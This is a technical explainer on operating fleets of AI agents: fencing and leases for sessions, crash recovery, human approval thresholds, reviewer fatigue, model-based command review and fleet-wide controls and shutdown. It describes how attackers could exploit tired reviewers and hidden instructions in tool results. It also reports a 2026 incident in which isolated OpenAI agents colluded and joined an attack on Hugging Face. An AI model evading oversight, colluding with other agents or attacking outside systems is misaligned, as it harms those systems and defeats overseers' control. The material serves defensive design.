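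A platform could use only a timeout, after which it treats A as dead and starts worker B. **Fencing** adds a rule that the gateway refuses all writes from a worker that no longer owns the session. Here is the same failure under both designs:

| Time | Timeout alone | Timeout and fencing |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A is working on the session | A is working on the session at epoch 7 |
| 12:03 | A loses its connection but keeps running | The same |
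| 12:05 | The gateway gives the session to B | The gateway gives the session to B at epoch 8 |
| 12:08 | B adds a message to the history | B adds a message at epoch 8 |
| 12:09 | A reconnects and adds its own message, without having seen B's | A presents epoch 7, the gateway refuses it, and A exits |

If a timeout is the only safeguard, the history now contains two agents' work, and the model reads it as one conversation on the next turn. For example, B might have removed a function that A reports having just tested.

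A longer timeout makes this less likely, but users then wait longer after a real crash. A could also check the time before each write and stop once its period has run out, but the machine could pause just after the check and write when it resumes. Fencing blocks that late write because the gateway compares the epochs when the write arrives, however long it was delayed. The gateway has to compare the epochs and write in one step, or B could take over in between.

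If A reconnects at 12:04, before another worker has replaced it, epoch 7 is still current, so the gateway admits A with the same credential. A then resends any live updates the gateway hasn't acknowledged and continues to receive the reply to its model call. OpenClaw's rule depends on who owns the session, not on how long the worker was away.

Both ideas are much older than AI agents. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in *Leases* (1989), for computers that kept copies of files from a shared server. A lease gave a computer rights over a file for a limited time, so if the computer crashed, the server only had to wait until the lease ran out.

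Google's Chubby, which Burrows described in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006), gave out locks that only one program could hold at a time. The holder could request a sequencer, a short string that included the lock's name and a generation number, and send it with each request to another server. That server could refuse requests from a previous holder. An owner epoch does the same job as the generation number. For servers that couldn't check sequencers, Chubby could keep a failed holder's lock unavailable for up to a minute, which made damage from late requests less likely but still possible.

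### Adding to the history

The epoch stops workers that don't own the session from writing, but the owner can still have an outdated copy of the history. OpenClaw guards against this with compare-and-swap, an operation that changes a value only if it is still what the caller expects.

Suppose the history ends at message 40. The worker sends two new messages, gives the batch a sequence number and marks it as following message 40. If message 40 is still the latest, the gateway adds the new messages as 41 and 42.

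If the connection breaks after the gateway saves the batch but before its reply arrives, the worker can't tell whether the write succeeded. It can safely send the batch again because the gateway recognises the sequence number and doesn't add the messages twice. OpenClaw's plan avoided promising "exactly-once" delivery, while the later security page uses "exactly-once" to describe the history. Both descriptions fit this design because a message may reach the gateway twice but appears in the history only once.

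If something else has added a message after number 40, the gateway refuses the batch and the worker stops the run. The worker doesn't attach its messages to the new end of the history, because the model wrote them without seeing the added message. OpenClaw accepts the loss of any messages the worker hadn't yet saved, and the gateway has to start a new run from the history it holds.

Model calls have a similar safeguard. The gateway records that it has accepted a call before notifying the worker, and saves the result before reporting the call complete. If it can't determine whether the result reached storage, it reports the failure and doesn't repeat the call.

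### What survives a dead machine

OpenClaw saves messages more often than it saves files, so the two can disagree after a crash:

| Part of the session | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| History | Every complete message that the gateway has saved | The message in progress, even if the user has seen part of it |
| Files | The files as of the last completed turn | Later edits, unless they exist somewhere else |
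| Git commits | Commits that the agent has pushed to GitHub | Commits that exist only on the worker |
| Running programs | Nothing | Test servers, background jobs and anything in their memory |

Suppose a turn edits 40 files over three hours and the machine fails ten minutes before the end. The history includes tool results that show successful edits, but the gateway still has the files as they were before the turn. OpenClaw rebuilds the model's context from the history for the next turn, so the agent may assume the edits exist. An operator can instruct agents to compare the files with the history after a failure.

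Regular pushes to GitHub would reduce the loss. At the start of each turn, a worker updates its copy of the project if the session's branch on GitHub is ahead, so a replacement can recover the pushed commits. The July plan also proposed copying the files periodically. The default of one copy per turn wouldn't help in this example, but a copy every 15 minutes would have limited the loss to 15 minutes of edits.

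After a session stops, the user's next message starts a replacement automatically if the gateway had safely released the machine. If the worker failed, the user has to dispatch the session again and retry the turn.

The gateway can also crash while it is renting a machine. Under the plan, it saves a record of the request, with a fixed operation number, before sending it. After a restart, it can use that number to find the machine and take it over, so it doesn't rent a second one and leave the first running unnoticed.

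### Moving a session and abandoning a worker

A planned move causes fewer losses because the old worker can cooperate. In the July plan, the gateway stops accepting new turns, ends the active turn, cancels pending approvals, waits for the last writes to the history and ends the worker's programs. It then raises the owner epoch, collects the files and activates the new owner.

A worker that has stopped responding can't finish its writes, stop its programs or hand over its files. The gateway can still raise the epoch, because it stores that number itself. This protects the history but doesn't recover the missing work.

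Paired devices, such as a user's laptop, often go offline for ordinary reasons, so by default OpenClaw waits and leaves the session assigned to the device. If the user chooses to continue on the gateway instead, OpenClaw warns that unsynced files may be lost, revokes the device's authority and resumes from the last files it received. It doesn't report that the program on the laptop has stopped. When the laptop reconnects, the gateway can finish shutting down the old worker, but this can't stop the session's new owner.

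Delayed commands from an operator's scripts can cause the same problem as delayed writes. A script that moves a session has to include the session's expected machine and owner epoch. If the session has moved since the script looked it up, the gateway rejects the command, so an old command can't interrupt the new worker.

The operator must also make sure that an abandoned cloud machine stops costing money. The provider may not have deleted a machine whose lease has ended. OpenClaw fences the worker, stops renewing the lease and asks the provider to remove the machine. If the removal fails, OpenClaw keeps the request open so that it can try again.

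### Emails, payments and pushes

Fencing can't undo what a worker has done outside the gateway. Suppose A's agent starts a script that pays an invoice, and A then loses its connection to the gateway but can still reach the payment service. The script finishes at 12:04. When A reconnects at 12:09, the gateway rejects its messages, including the one that reports the payment. The history B works from still shows the invoice as unpaid, so B may pay it again.

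Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that makes them treat repeated requests as one payment. This helps only if both workers send the same key, so the key should come from the invoice or the session's history, not from the owner epoch or a random number that worker A generated.

An operator can also offer such actions only as tools on the gateway. A cut-off worker then can't start a payment, and the gateway has its own record of any payment the gateway started. Email usually has no equivalent of an idempotency key, so sending it through the gateway, perhaps with a person's approval, seems safer than letting workers send it directly.

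Pushing code is only partly protected. A's GitHub token may keep working until it expires. Git normally rejects a push if the branch contains commits that the sender doesn't have, so A can't accidentally overwrite B's work, although a forced push could. When OpenClaw's gateway publishes a session's accepted files itself, it uses compare-and-swap on GitHub too, so the branch changes only if it still points to the commit the gateway expects.

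### Workers that customers run

Companies can also run workers for Cursor's agents on their own machines. The harness stays in Cursor's cloud, and the worker runs the tool calls. Cursor's *Team Pools* describes how a request waits in a queue until a worker claims it. A company can instead run a controller that claims the request for a particular worker and then starts that worker. Cursor rejects a second claim while the first is live, so the company has to release the first claim before another worker can take over.

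If the worker disconnects, Cursor by default immediately gives the agent's next message to a different machine, which doesn't have the old one's files. A company can instead set a reconnect window, such as 15 minutes, and use that time to restore a snapshot of the old machine under the same worker ID. If the worker doesn't reconnect in time, the claim expires and any worker can take the request.

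Cursor and OpenClaw both allow only one owner per session at a time, but Cursor describes using claims and time limits, while OpenClaw describes using a number that increases. A late worker is probably less able to damage a session at Cursor, where workers only return tool results. OpenClaw's workers need stricter checks because they write to the session history themselves.

Cursor's worker credentials have become more limited. In the September version of Cursor's *Team Pools* page, the controller passed its own service account key to each worker it started. That key can also claim requests from the queue, so an agent that found it could try to claim other people's work. OpenClaw's worker protocol doesn't allow this. By November, a Cursor worker could instead log in with a token created for a single claim.

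Anthropic offers a similar arrangement for Managed Agents. According to *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the customer's worker authenticates with a key for the environment, and the environment acts as a queue of sessions. Anthropic warns customers to keep their main Claude API key off the worker's machine because the agent's tools could read it.

Anthropic's *Work*, the reference for this queue, describes a lease that uses compare-and-swap. Suppose worker A receives a session but freezes before acknowledging it. After five seconds, by default, the queue can offer the session to worker B. B sends a first heartbeat with the value `NO_HEARTBEAT`, which claims the lease only if no other worker has. If A then resumes and sends the same value, it gets an error. Each time B extends the lease, it must send the exact time the server recorded for its previous heartbeat.

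This check is optional, so a company that writes its own worker has to remember to include it. The check also protects only the lease. Worker A may have started a command before it detected that it had lost the session, and the error can't undo that command's effects.

OpenAI's self-hosted environments give each session its own environment ID instead of using a shared queue. Each session also needs its own executor, the program that runs the agent's commands. The customer's application decides where to start the executor, so it also has to avoid starting two for the same session.

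## When a person must approve an action

An admitted worker with the right software can still run a command that deletes a customer's data, and fencing can't restore the data. The platform therefore needs a rule for when an agent must stop and wait for a person to approve an action.

People can approve four different things during one task. Suppose Alice's agent is fixing a bug in an online shop:

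| Approval | What the person decides | When | A problem it comes too late or too early to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Whether this machine may run the company's sessions | Before the session arrives | An agent that misuses a genuine machine |
| Command | Whether the agent may delete this folder | Before the command runs | A bug in the finished code |
| Result | Whether the fix is correct | After the agent finishes, before the team accepts the code | An email the agent has already sent |
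| Release | Whether customers should get the new version | Before it goes live | A password that leaked while the agent was working |

A person who approves a worker knows little about the commands that will run on it, and even a careful review of the finished code can't undo what the agent did while writing it. Command approvals are the hardest to organise because there are so many of them.

### A threshold for asking

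A **sign-off threshold** is the rule that determines which actions need human approval and how many people must approve them. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a simple one, in which a person must approve any agent action that changes a system, such as merging code or updating a ticket. This rule is easy to explain, but it requires the same approval for correcting a typo in a ticket as for changing the payment code.

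A more selective rule compares the benefit of asking with the cost. The platform should ask when

$$p \times H \times d > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action causes harm, $H$ is the size of the harm, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and $c$ is the cost of asking. The cost includes the reviewer's time, the agent's delay and the risk that the reviewer refuses a good action.

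Suppose a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying work worth $10,000, and the reviewer would catch half of such commands. Asking for approval then saves 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.5 = $5 on average. A two-minute review by an engineer at $90 an hour costs $3, so the platform should ask. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as paid testers did in an Anthropic experiment described below, asking would save $1.36 and wouldn't be worth the interruption.

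Operators rarely have good values for these quantities, and reasonable people may disagree about them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers may differ more or less, but an operator has to choose how much risk to accept.

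The reviewer's chance of catching a problem also depends on how many requests they have already reviewed. Turan modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when about 64% of all actions were sent for approval, and 57% got through when every action was sent.

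An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. If the platform requests approval for 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests. The malicious action is the 45th request, and the tired reviewer approves it 40% of the time. If the platform requested approval for 26% of routine actions, the reviewer would stay alert until the attacker had sent about 100 actions. These results depend on the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agent actions. If the curve is even roughly right, each unnecessary request makes the reviewer's next decision less reliable.

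### Actions that nobody can undo

A team can find an agent's bad edit when reviewing the result and restore the old file, so requiring approval before each edit prevents little extra harm. Approval matters more before an irreversible action, because a later review can't undo it.

The threshold formula is also less trustworthy for irreversible actions. If the operator has underestimated the chance of harm by a factor of ten, a run of small mistakes would reveal the error when actions are reversible, but the first irreversible mistake might be deleting the company's only backup. It seems safer to exempt irreversible actions from the formula and have the platform either always ask for approval or never allow them.

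Claude Code leaves some actions to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check that never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them must leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

You often can't tell from a command's name whether you can undo it. For example, you can undo deleting a folder on a rented worker only if the gateway has a copy. Claude Code's check therefore looks up whether a project has uncommitted work before the agent discards changes, and whether a repository is public before the agent pushes code to it.

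Some actions justify a second approver. If each reviewer independently catches half of all harmful actions, two catch 75%. In the $10,000 example, the second review saves an average of $2.50 but costs $3. If the possible loss were $100,000, it would save an average of $25. The gain shrinks if the second reviewer sees the first approval and trusts it.

Two approvals also protect the company from one person with a stolen account or bad intentions. A company might therefore require them for large payments, backup deletions and releases to all customers, where one person could cause a loss the company couldn't recover from. The person who started the agent's task shouldn't count as one of the two.

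Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent, trained people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for some policing, migration, border and asylum work. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary coding agents, but a company could copy its requirement that each person check separately.

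### How many agents one person can serve

If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, an agent that takes 200 actions a day takes a harmful one about once every 50 days. A fleet of 1,000 such agents takes 200,000 actions a day, of which about 20 are harmful. Reviewing every action for ten seconds would take about 556 hours a day, or 70 people working eight hours each.

Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many agents one person can supervise if the agents ask less often. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed this formula in 2004 for one person directing several search-and-rescue robots:

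$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{activity time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot. If an agent works for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes to review, 30 / 2 = 15 agents can work while the person reviews one more, so one person can serve at most 16. A fleet of 100 agents then needs at least 100 / 16 = 6.25 reviewers, which means seven people at a time, or 21 to cover three shifts a day.

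Queues form well before this limit because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If working times and review times both vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 5.4 minutes when 16 agents share a reviewer. The reviewer is still idle 14% of the time. With ten agents, the average wait falls to 1.9 minutes.

Reviewers can shorten the wait by sharing one queue. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, models approval requests with a formula that call centres use. If 100 agents each send one request every 32 minutes, reviewers receive 3.125 requests a minute in total. With seven reviewers, agents wait 1.9 minutes on average, and with eight, about half a minute. Six reviewers can answer only three requests a minute, so the backlog grows until so many agents are waiting that new requests arrive more slowly.

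*SARC* also points out that a review is useless if it comes too late to reverse the action. If a mail service holds messages for five minutes before sending them and reviewers take six minutes to respond, the messages go out before the review. The operator then has to add reviewers, require approval for fewer actions or block that kind of action. Letting actions proceed whenever nobody answers would remove the protection when reviewers are busiest. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw denies approval requests by default if no approval screen is available.

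*Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI assistance can reduce the average time per task but increase waiting if some tasks go wrong and take much longer. Suppose a reviewer gets 15 requests an hour and spends exactly two minutes on each. Requests wait one minute on average before review. An AI summary then cuts most reviews to one minute, but one in 20 summaries is misleading and leads to a 15-minute investigation. The average review time falls to 1.7 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 2.7 minutes.

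Each review is likely to take longer than two minutes as the fleet grows. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to rise with more robots, because the person must work out which one needs attention and then remember what it was doing. If each review took three minutes, one person could serve only 11 agents. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) finds that older fan-out models are often too optimistic, partly because they do not separate what a robot can do from how people behave.

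Agents can also reduce the load themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies requests for information rather than approval, and in its model an agent can keep searching for the answer while it waits for a reply. An agent that needs permission can't get it by searching, but it can often work on another part of the task.

### How well people review

These calculations assume that each request gets a real review. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if only 1 in 10,000 were harmful. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they will say no when the question is worth thinking about. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

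Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

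Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so putting a tester behind it would have caught only those six.

The testers were not risking their own projects or data, which may have made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. Even so, the difference is so large that it would probably shrink but not disappear if real users were more careful.

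Evidence from real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But some engineers switch to manual approval when they work on production systems, where a mistake can do more damage, so the two groups of sessions may have involved quite different work.

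People without a software background did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The participants used one of three permission systems:

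| System | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the system asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model reviews first and asks about some | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In the third group, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and usually said yes when asked later. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

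Some of these actions were fairly helpful, and most people would hardly object to a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The study lasted only about 11 minutes, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue. Yan filled up the third group with later recruits, so assignment wasn't fully random. Still, people who wrote the rules themselves were no better protected, and participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

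Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Coding agents often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

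People also review finished code less thoroughly as the volume rises. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. The company came close to the target after ten months.

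The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout and handled the extra work by approving more changes without comment.

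The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure could miss bugs that take months to appear. The study also covers a single company that chose to adopt AI heavily, and it can't separate the goal's effect from everything else that changed there. It does show that people can formally remain in the process while examining much less of the work.

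### Letting a model review commands

Claude Code's automatic mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version worked:

1. Claude Code allows actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project without further review.
2. For other actions, including shell commands, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block when in doubt.
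3. If the quick check blocks the action, the model reasons about it in more detail and may allow it after all.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive web pages or other tool results either, so instructions hidden in them can't influence its decision.

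In tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

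At these rates, about 17 of the 20 harmful actions in the fleet of 1,000 agents would be blocked each day, along with about 800 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the blocks would be correct. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each block, the reviews would take 27 hours a day, so it is very important that the agent can usually find another approach by itself.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found many more misses than Anthropic had. One important cause was that automatic mode doesn't check edits to project files. A result review can still catch a bad edit, provided nothing has run the edited file yet.

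Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that with automatic review Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If the interval rose from 30 minutes to 270, one person could serve up to 136 agents by the fan-out formula. The remaining requests would probably be harder, though, and take more than two minutes each.

Developers also use models to check finished work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one developer who has models from different companies review each other's code, since each misses different problems. Another developer runs separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Like asking a second person, this works less well if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

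### What an approval in OpenClaw covers

An agent could do something different from what a person approved. Suppose Alice approves `rm -rf build` to delete the `build` folder in her project. If the agent runs the same command in another directory, it would delete a different folder.

OpenClaw therefore ties each decision about a worker's command to the exact command, the working directory, a fingerprint of the environment settings and whether the command runs in an interactive terminal. Just before running the command, the worker checks these details again. It refuses to run the command if any detail is missing or different, or if its connection to the gateway has been replaced since the decision.

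A script can change after a person approves it, even if its name stays the same. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw tries to tie approvals on paired devices to the script file as well as the command, and it won't run the command if the file has changed. The protection is incomplete because a script may load other files that OpenClaw hasn't identified.

When a person approves a worker's command, the approval covers one execution. If Alice allows the worker to deploy a test version, it has to ask again before deploying another, because the code may have changed by then. This is safer than a permanent permission, but it produces more requests, which adds to the approver's fatigue.

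OpenClaw makes an exception for Codex sessions that use a remote machine. A user can give the gateway standing permission to start the program that runs Codex's commands there. The permission lasts at most 30 days and ends when the gateway restarts. Before each start, the gateway checks that the session, machine and workspace are still the approved ones.

Granting this standing permission is closer to approving a worker than approving one command, because the program isn't confined to its workspace. The separate low-privilege account that OpenClaw recommends probably limits the potential damage more than the 30-day expiry does.

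### Commands on disposable workers

OpenClaw's July 2026 plan let agents run any command on a cloud worker without asking, and the threshold formula supports that decision. The worker was a disposable machine without credentials or direct internet access, so the worst likely outcome was a ruined copy of the project. Almost no command would have justified interrupting a person for approval.

Under the plan, the gateway would instead check the work when it came back. It would verify that new commits built on the version it had sent out, and stop if they didn't. Approvals for pushing code and opening pull requests would stay on the gateway.

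In the later documentation, the gateway applies the operator's review setting to commands on workers as well. If the setting is automatic, a reviewer configured on the gateway examines each command, and OpenClaw asks a person about any that need human approval.

The change makes sense because workers now receive a GitHub token and may have open internet access. A command can overwrite a shared branch or upload private code, and deleting the machine afterwards doesn't undo either one. Checking the returned files wouldn't help, because the harm is outside those files. The July approach is still defensible if the operator withholds the token and closes the network.

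### Restricting the environment

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs problems in companies' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026), two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, argue that asking for human approval more often is the wrong way to make such an agent safe, because a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time.

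The engineers assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, either on its own or because an attacker has planted instructions in a log file. Because a prompt can't guarantee good behaviour and the agent may be able to bypass any control within its reach, they put the controls in the system around it, so that it can safely take many more actions without asking. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* similarly said of automatic checks on coding agents that "a hook is code; it fires every time".

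This approach makes harm less likely and less severe, and a restriction is still effective after 50 requests, when a reviewer may be tired. Reviewers see fewer routine prompts, so they may examine the remaining ones more carefully.

A restriction can only enforce limits that someone could specify in advance. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. For example, an agent allowed to edit a project might rewrite 30 files to fix one bug. A sandbox would allow all of those edits, but a colleague could see at once that the change is too big.

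Mehta and Agarwal accept that people should review irreversible actions with serious consequences. Despite the results of its experiment, Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment tested people who had seen a stream of routine prompts, so it doesn't show how well an engineer would handle one important question a day.

Several of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a payroll software company, uses automatic mode for most tasks but checks each action himself when an agent works on production infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads Claude's reviews of other people's code before they go out. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set automatic mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. A network rule could restrict those messages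 to colleagues, but it couldn't prevent a tactless message or one Magnussen wouldn't want to send.

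## Controls that sit above the whole fleet

Reviewers and network rules usually deal with one session at a time, but a fleet can do harm while every session stays within its limits. If each of 1,000 sessions may read 50 customer records an hour, the fleet can copy 50,000 an hour, although nobody would have approved a single request for that many. Permissions can also combine. If one agent may read a confidential plan and write to the company's internal wiki, and another may read the wiki and update the public website, together they can publish the plan, which neither could do alone.

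Sessions can also influence one another through the services they share. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

To catch such patterns, an operator needs a **control layer**, software outside the agents that enforces permissions, records actions and can stop sessions.

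### The same mistake in many sessions

Agents that never communicate can still fail together, because a fleet often runs many copies of one model. Suppose each of 1,000 sessions has a 1% chance of misreading an instruction, so that 10 misread it on average. If $n$ is the number of sessions, $p$ the chance of a mistake and $\rho$ the correlation between any two sessions' mistakes, the standard deviation of the total is

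$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

With independent mistakes ($\rho = 0$), $\sigma$ is about 3, and 40 mistakes at once would be extremely unlikely. With a correlation of only 0.1, $\sigma$ is about 32, and 40 mistakes would be unremarkable. With a correlation of 1, all 1,000 sessions make the mistake one time in 100, and otherwise none do. The average is 10 mistakes in all three cases, so a low error rate in testing is a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.

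The correlation for real agents is uncertain. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation that led to the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Shared difficulty probably pushed many agents toward the same behaviour, but the agents were also influencing one another, and the 93% figure doesn't separate the two effects.

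### Permissions, proxies and records

The control layer's first job is to set each agent's permissions where the agent can't change them. NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace, a reference design that companies build for themselves, keeps the rules in a central system and sends them to each workspace as a signed bundle. The workspace checks that the rules are still active before every action. Editing the local copy would invalidate the signature, so an agent couldn't give itself more access undetected.

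A permission check compares one request at a time with the rules, so it can't catch a harmful use of a permitted action, or two agents that together publish a confidential plan. A faulty central rule can also quickly reach every workspace. Operators can reduce that risk by testing a rule before enforcing it. For example, Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a report-only mode that shows what a policy would have blocked without blocking it.

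The rules don't affect requests that bypass the software enforcing them, so the control layer also sends requests through a proxy. NVIDIA's design has one proxy that holds the real passwords and gives agents short-lived tokens, and a separate gateway that sets quotas on model calls. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running companies' agents, all agent traffic to the customer's own resources passes through the Data Proxy. A proxy can record and block the requests it receives, but it can't do the same for a script that deletes files inside the sandbox or a connection that takes another route.

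Checks on content can have gaps too. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced an optional filter for Foundry that checks each prompt before it reaches the agent's code and each response before it reaches the user. But a hidden instruction on a web page reaches the agent between those two checks, in the result of a tool call. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* lists separate checks on tool calls and their results, but these were still in preview in October, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production work.

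The control layer must also record who did what and for whom. A useful entry might show that Alice's session 417, running version 12 of the support agent on worker 88, changed a customer's address at 14:03 under a particular rule. NVIDIA's design records logins, rule changes, allowed and blocked connections, and tool use in one central log. On Foundry, agents built with Microsoft's hosting libraries send records of their activity by default.

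Microsoft gives each hosted agent its own identity, but not each session, so the customer has to label each request with its session and user to tell sessions apart in the records. Entra also lets a company name a sponsor for each agent blueprint, the template for creating agent identities. Microsoft makes the sponsor accountable for the agent's purpose, so an investigator has someone to call, but this doesn't identify who started a particular session.

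A record helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. One team at OpenAI noticed warning signs in late May 2026, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant the signs were. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not applied it to these evaluations. Based on a retrospective test, the company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had already improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

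### Adding up activity

Fleet-wide totals can reveal a change too small to notice in any one session. Suppose the control layer normally refuses two requests a day from each of 1,000 sessions. If refusals rise by 10% in every session, each one still looks normal, but the fleet's daily total rises from 2,000 to 2,200. If the refusals occur independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 45, so an increase of 200 is very unlikely to be chance.

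A rise in the fleet's refused requests could still have an innocent cause, such as a new rule that blocks a common request. If one session makes 50 extra refused requests, the fleet's total barely changes, though that session's count jumps from two to 52. An operator therefore needs alarms on both the fleet's total and each session's count.

A fleet-wide total can also serve as a hard limit. Suppose the fleet may read 5,000 customer records an hour and has read 4,990 when 100 sessions each request ten more. If the control layer checks all the requests before updating the count, it may allow every one, and the total reaches 5,990. To prevent this, it has to check the count and reserve the ten records for each request in a single step. Every request then depends on one counter, and a busy team can use up the whole fleet's allowance unless each team has its own limit.

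Slow copying can stay under an hourly limit. If the limit is 5,000 records an hour, a fleet can copy 4,000 an hour and reach 672,000 in a week without exceeding it. A weekly limit would catch this, but the right number depends on how much of the company's data its agents normally need.

### Stopping 1,000 sessions

After the July incident, OpenAI set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

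If each agent makes a decision about every 80 seconds, as Anthropic's figures suggest, 1,000 agents make about 22,500 decisions in the 30 minutes while people investigate. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. False alarms would then interrupt work without anyone's approval, so it might be better for an automatic system to pause sessions first and let a person decide whether to delete them.

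OpenClaw's documentation describes how to stop one session, and an operator can apply the same steps to a fleet. Suppose 990 sessions run on rented machines and 10 on users' laptops, and 200 of the 1,000 are in the middle of a turn. When the operator sends the stop order, 12 rented machines and eight laptops have lost contact with the gateway.

| Step | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
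| Refuse new turns | Idle sessions, queued messages and new child sessions | The 200 active turns and any background programs |
| Revoke credentials | Model calls and writes that go through the gateway | Running commands, and tokens that outside services still accept |
| End running processes | All programs on the 980 workers that respond | Programs on the 20 workers that don't |
| Destroy the rented machines and confirm it | 986 machines, including eight that had lost contact | Four machines whose deletion failed, and the eight laptops |

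The operator can confirm that 988 sessions have stopped, but the other 12 may still be running.

A script that stops the fleet should complete each step for every session before moving to the next step. If it stopped sessions one at a time, at 30 seconds each, the last one would keep working for more than eight hours. Refusing new turns could take effect almost immediately, because the gateway controls when turns start.

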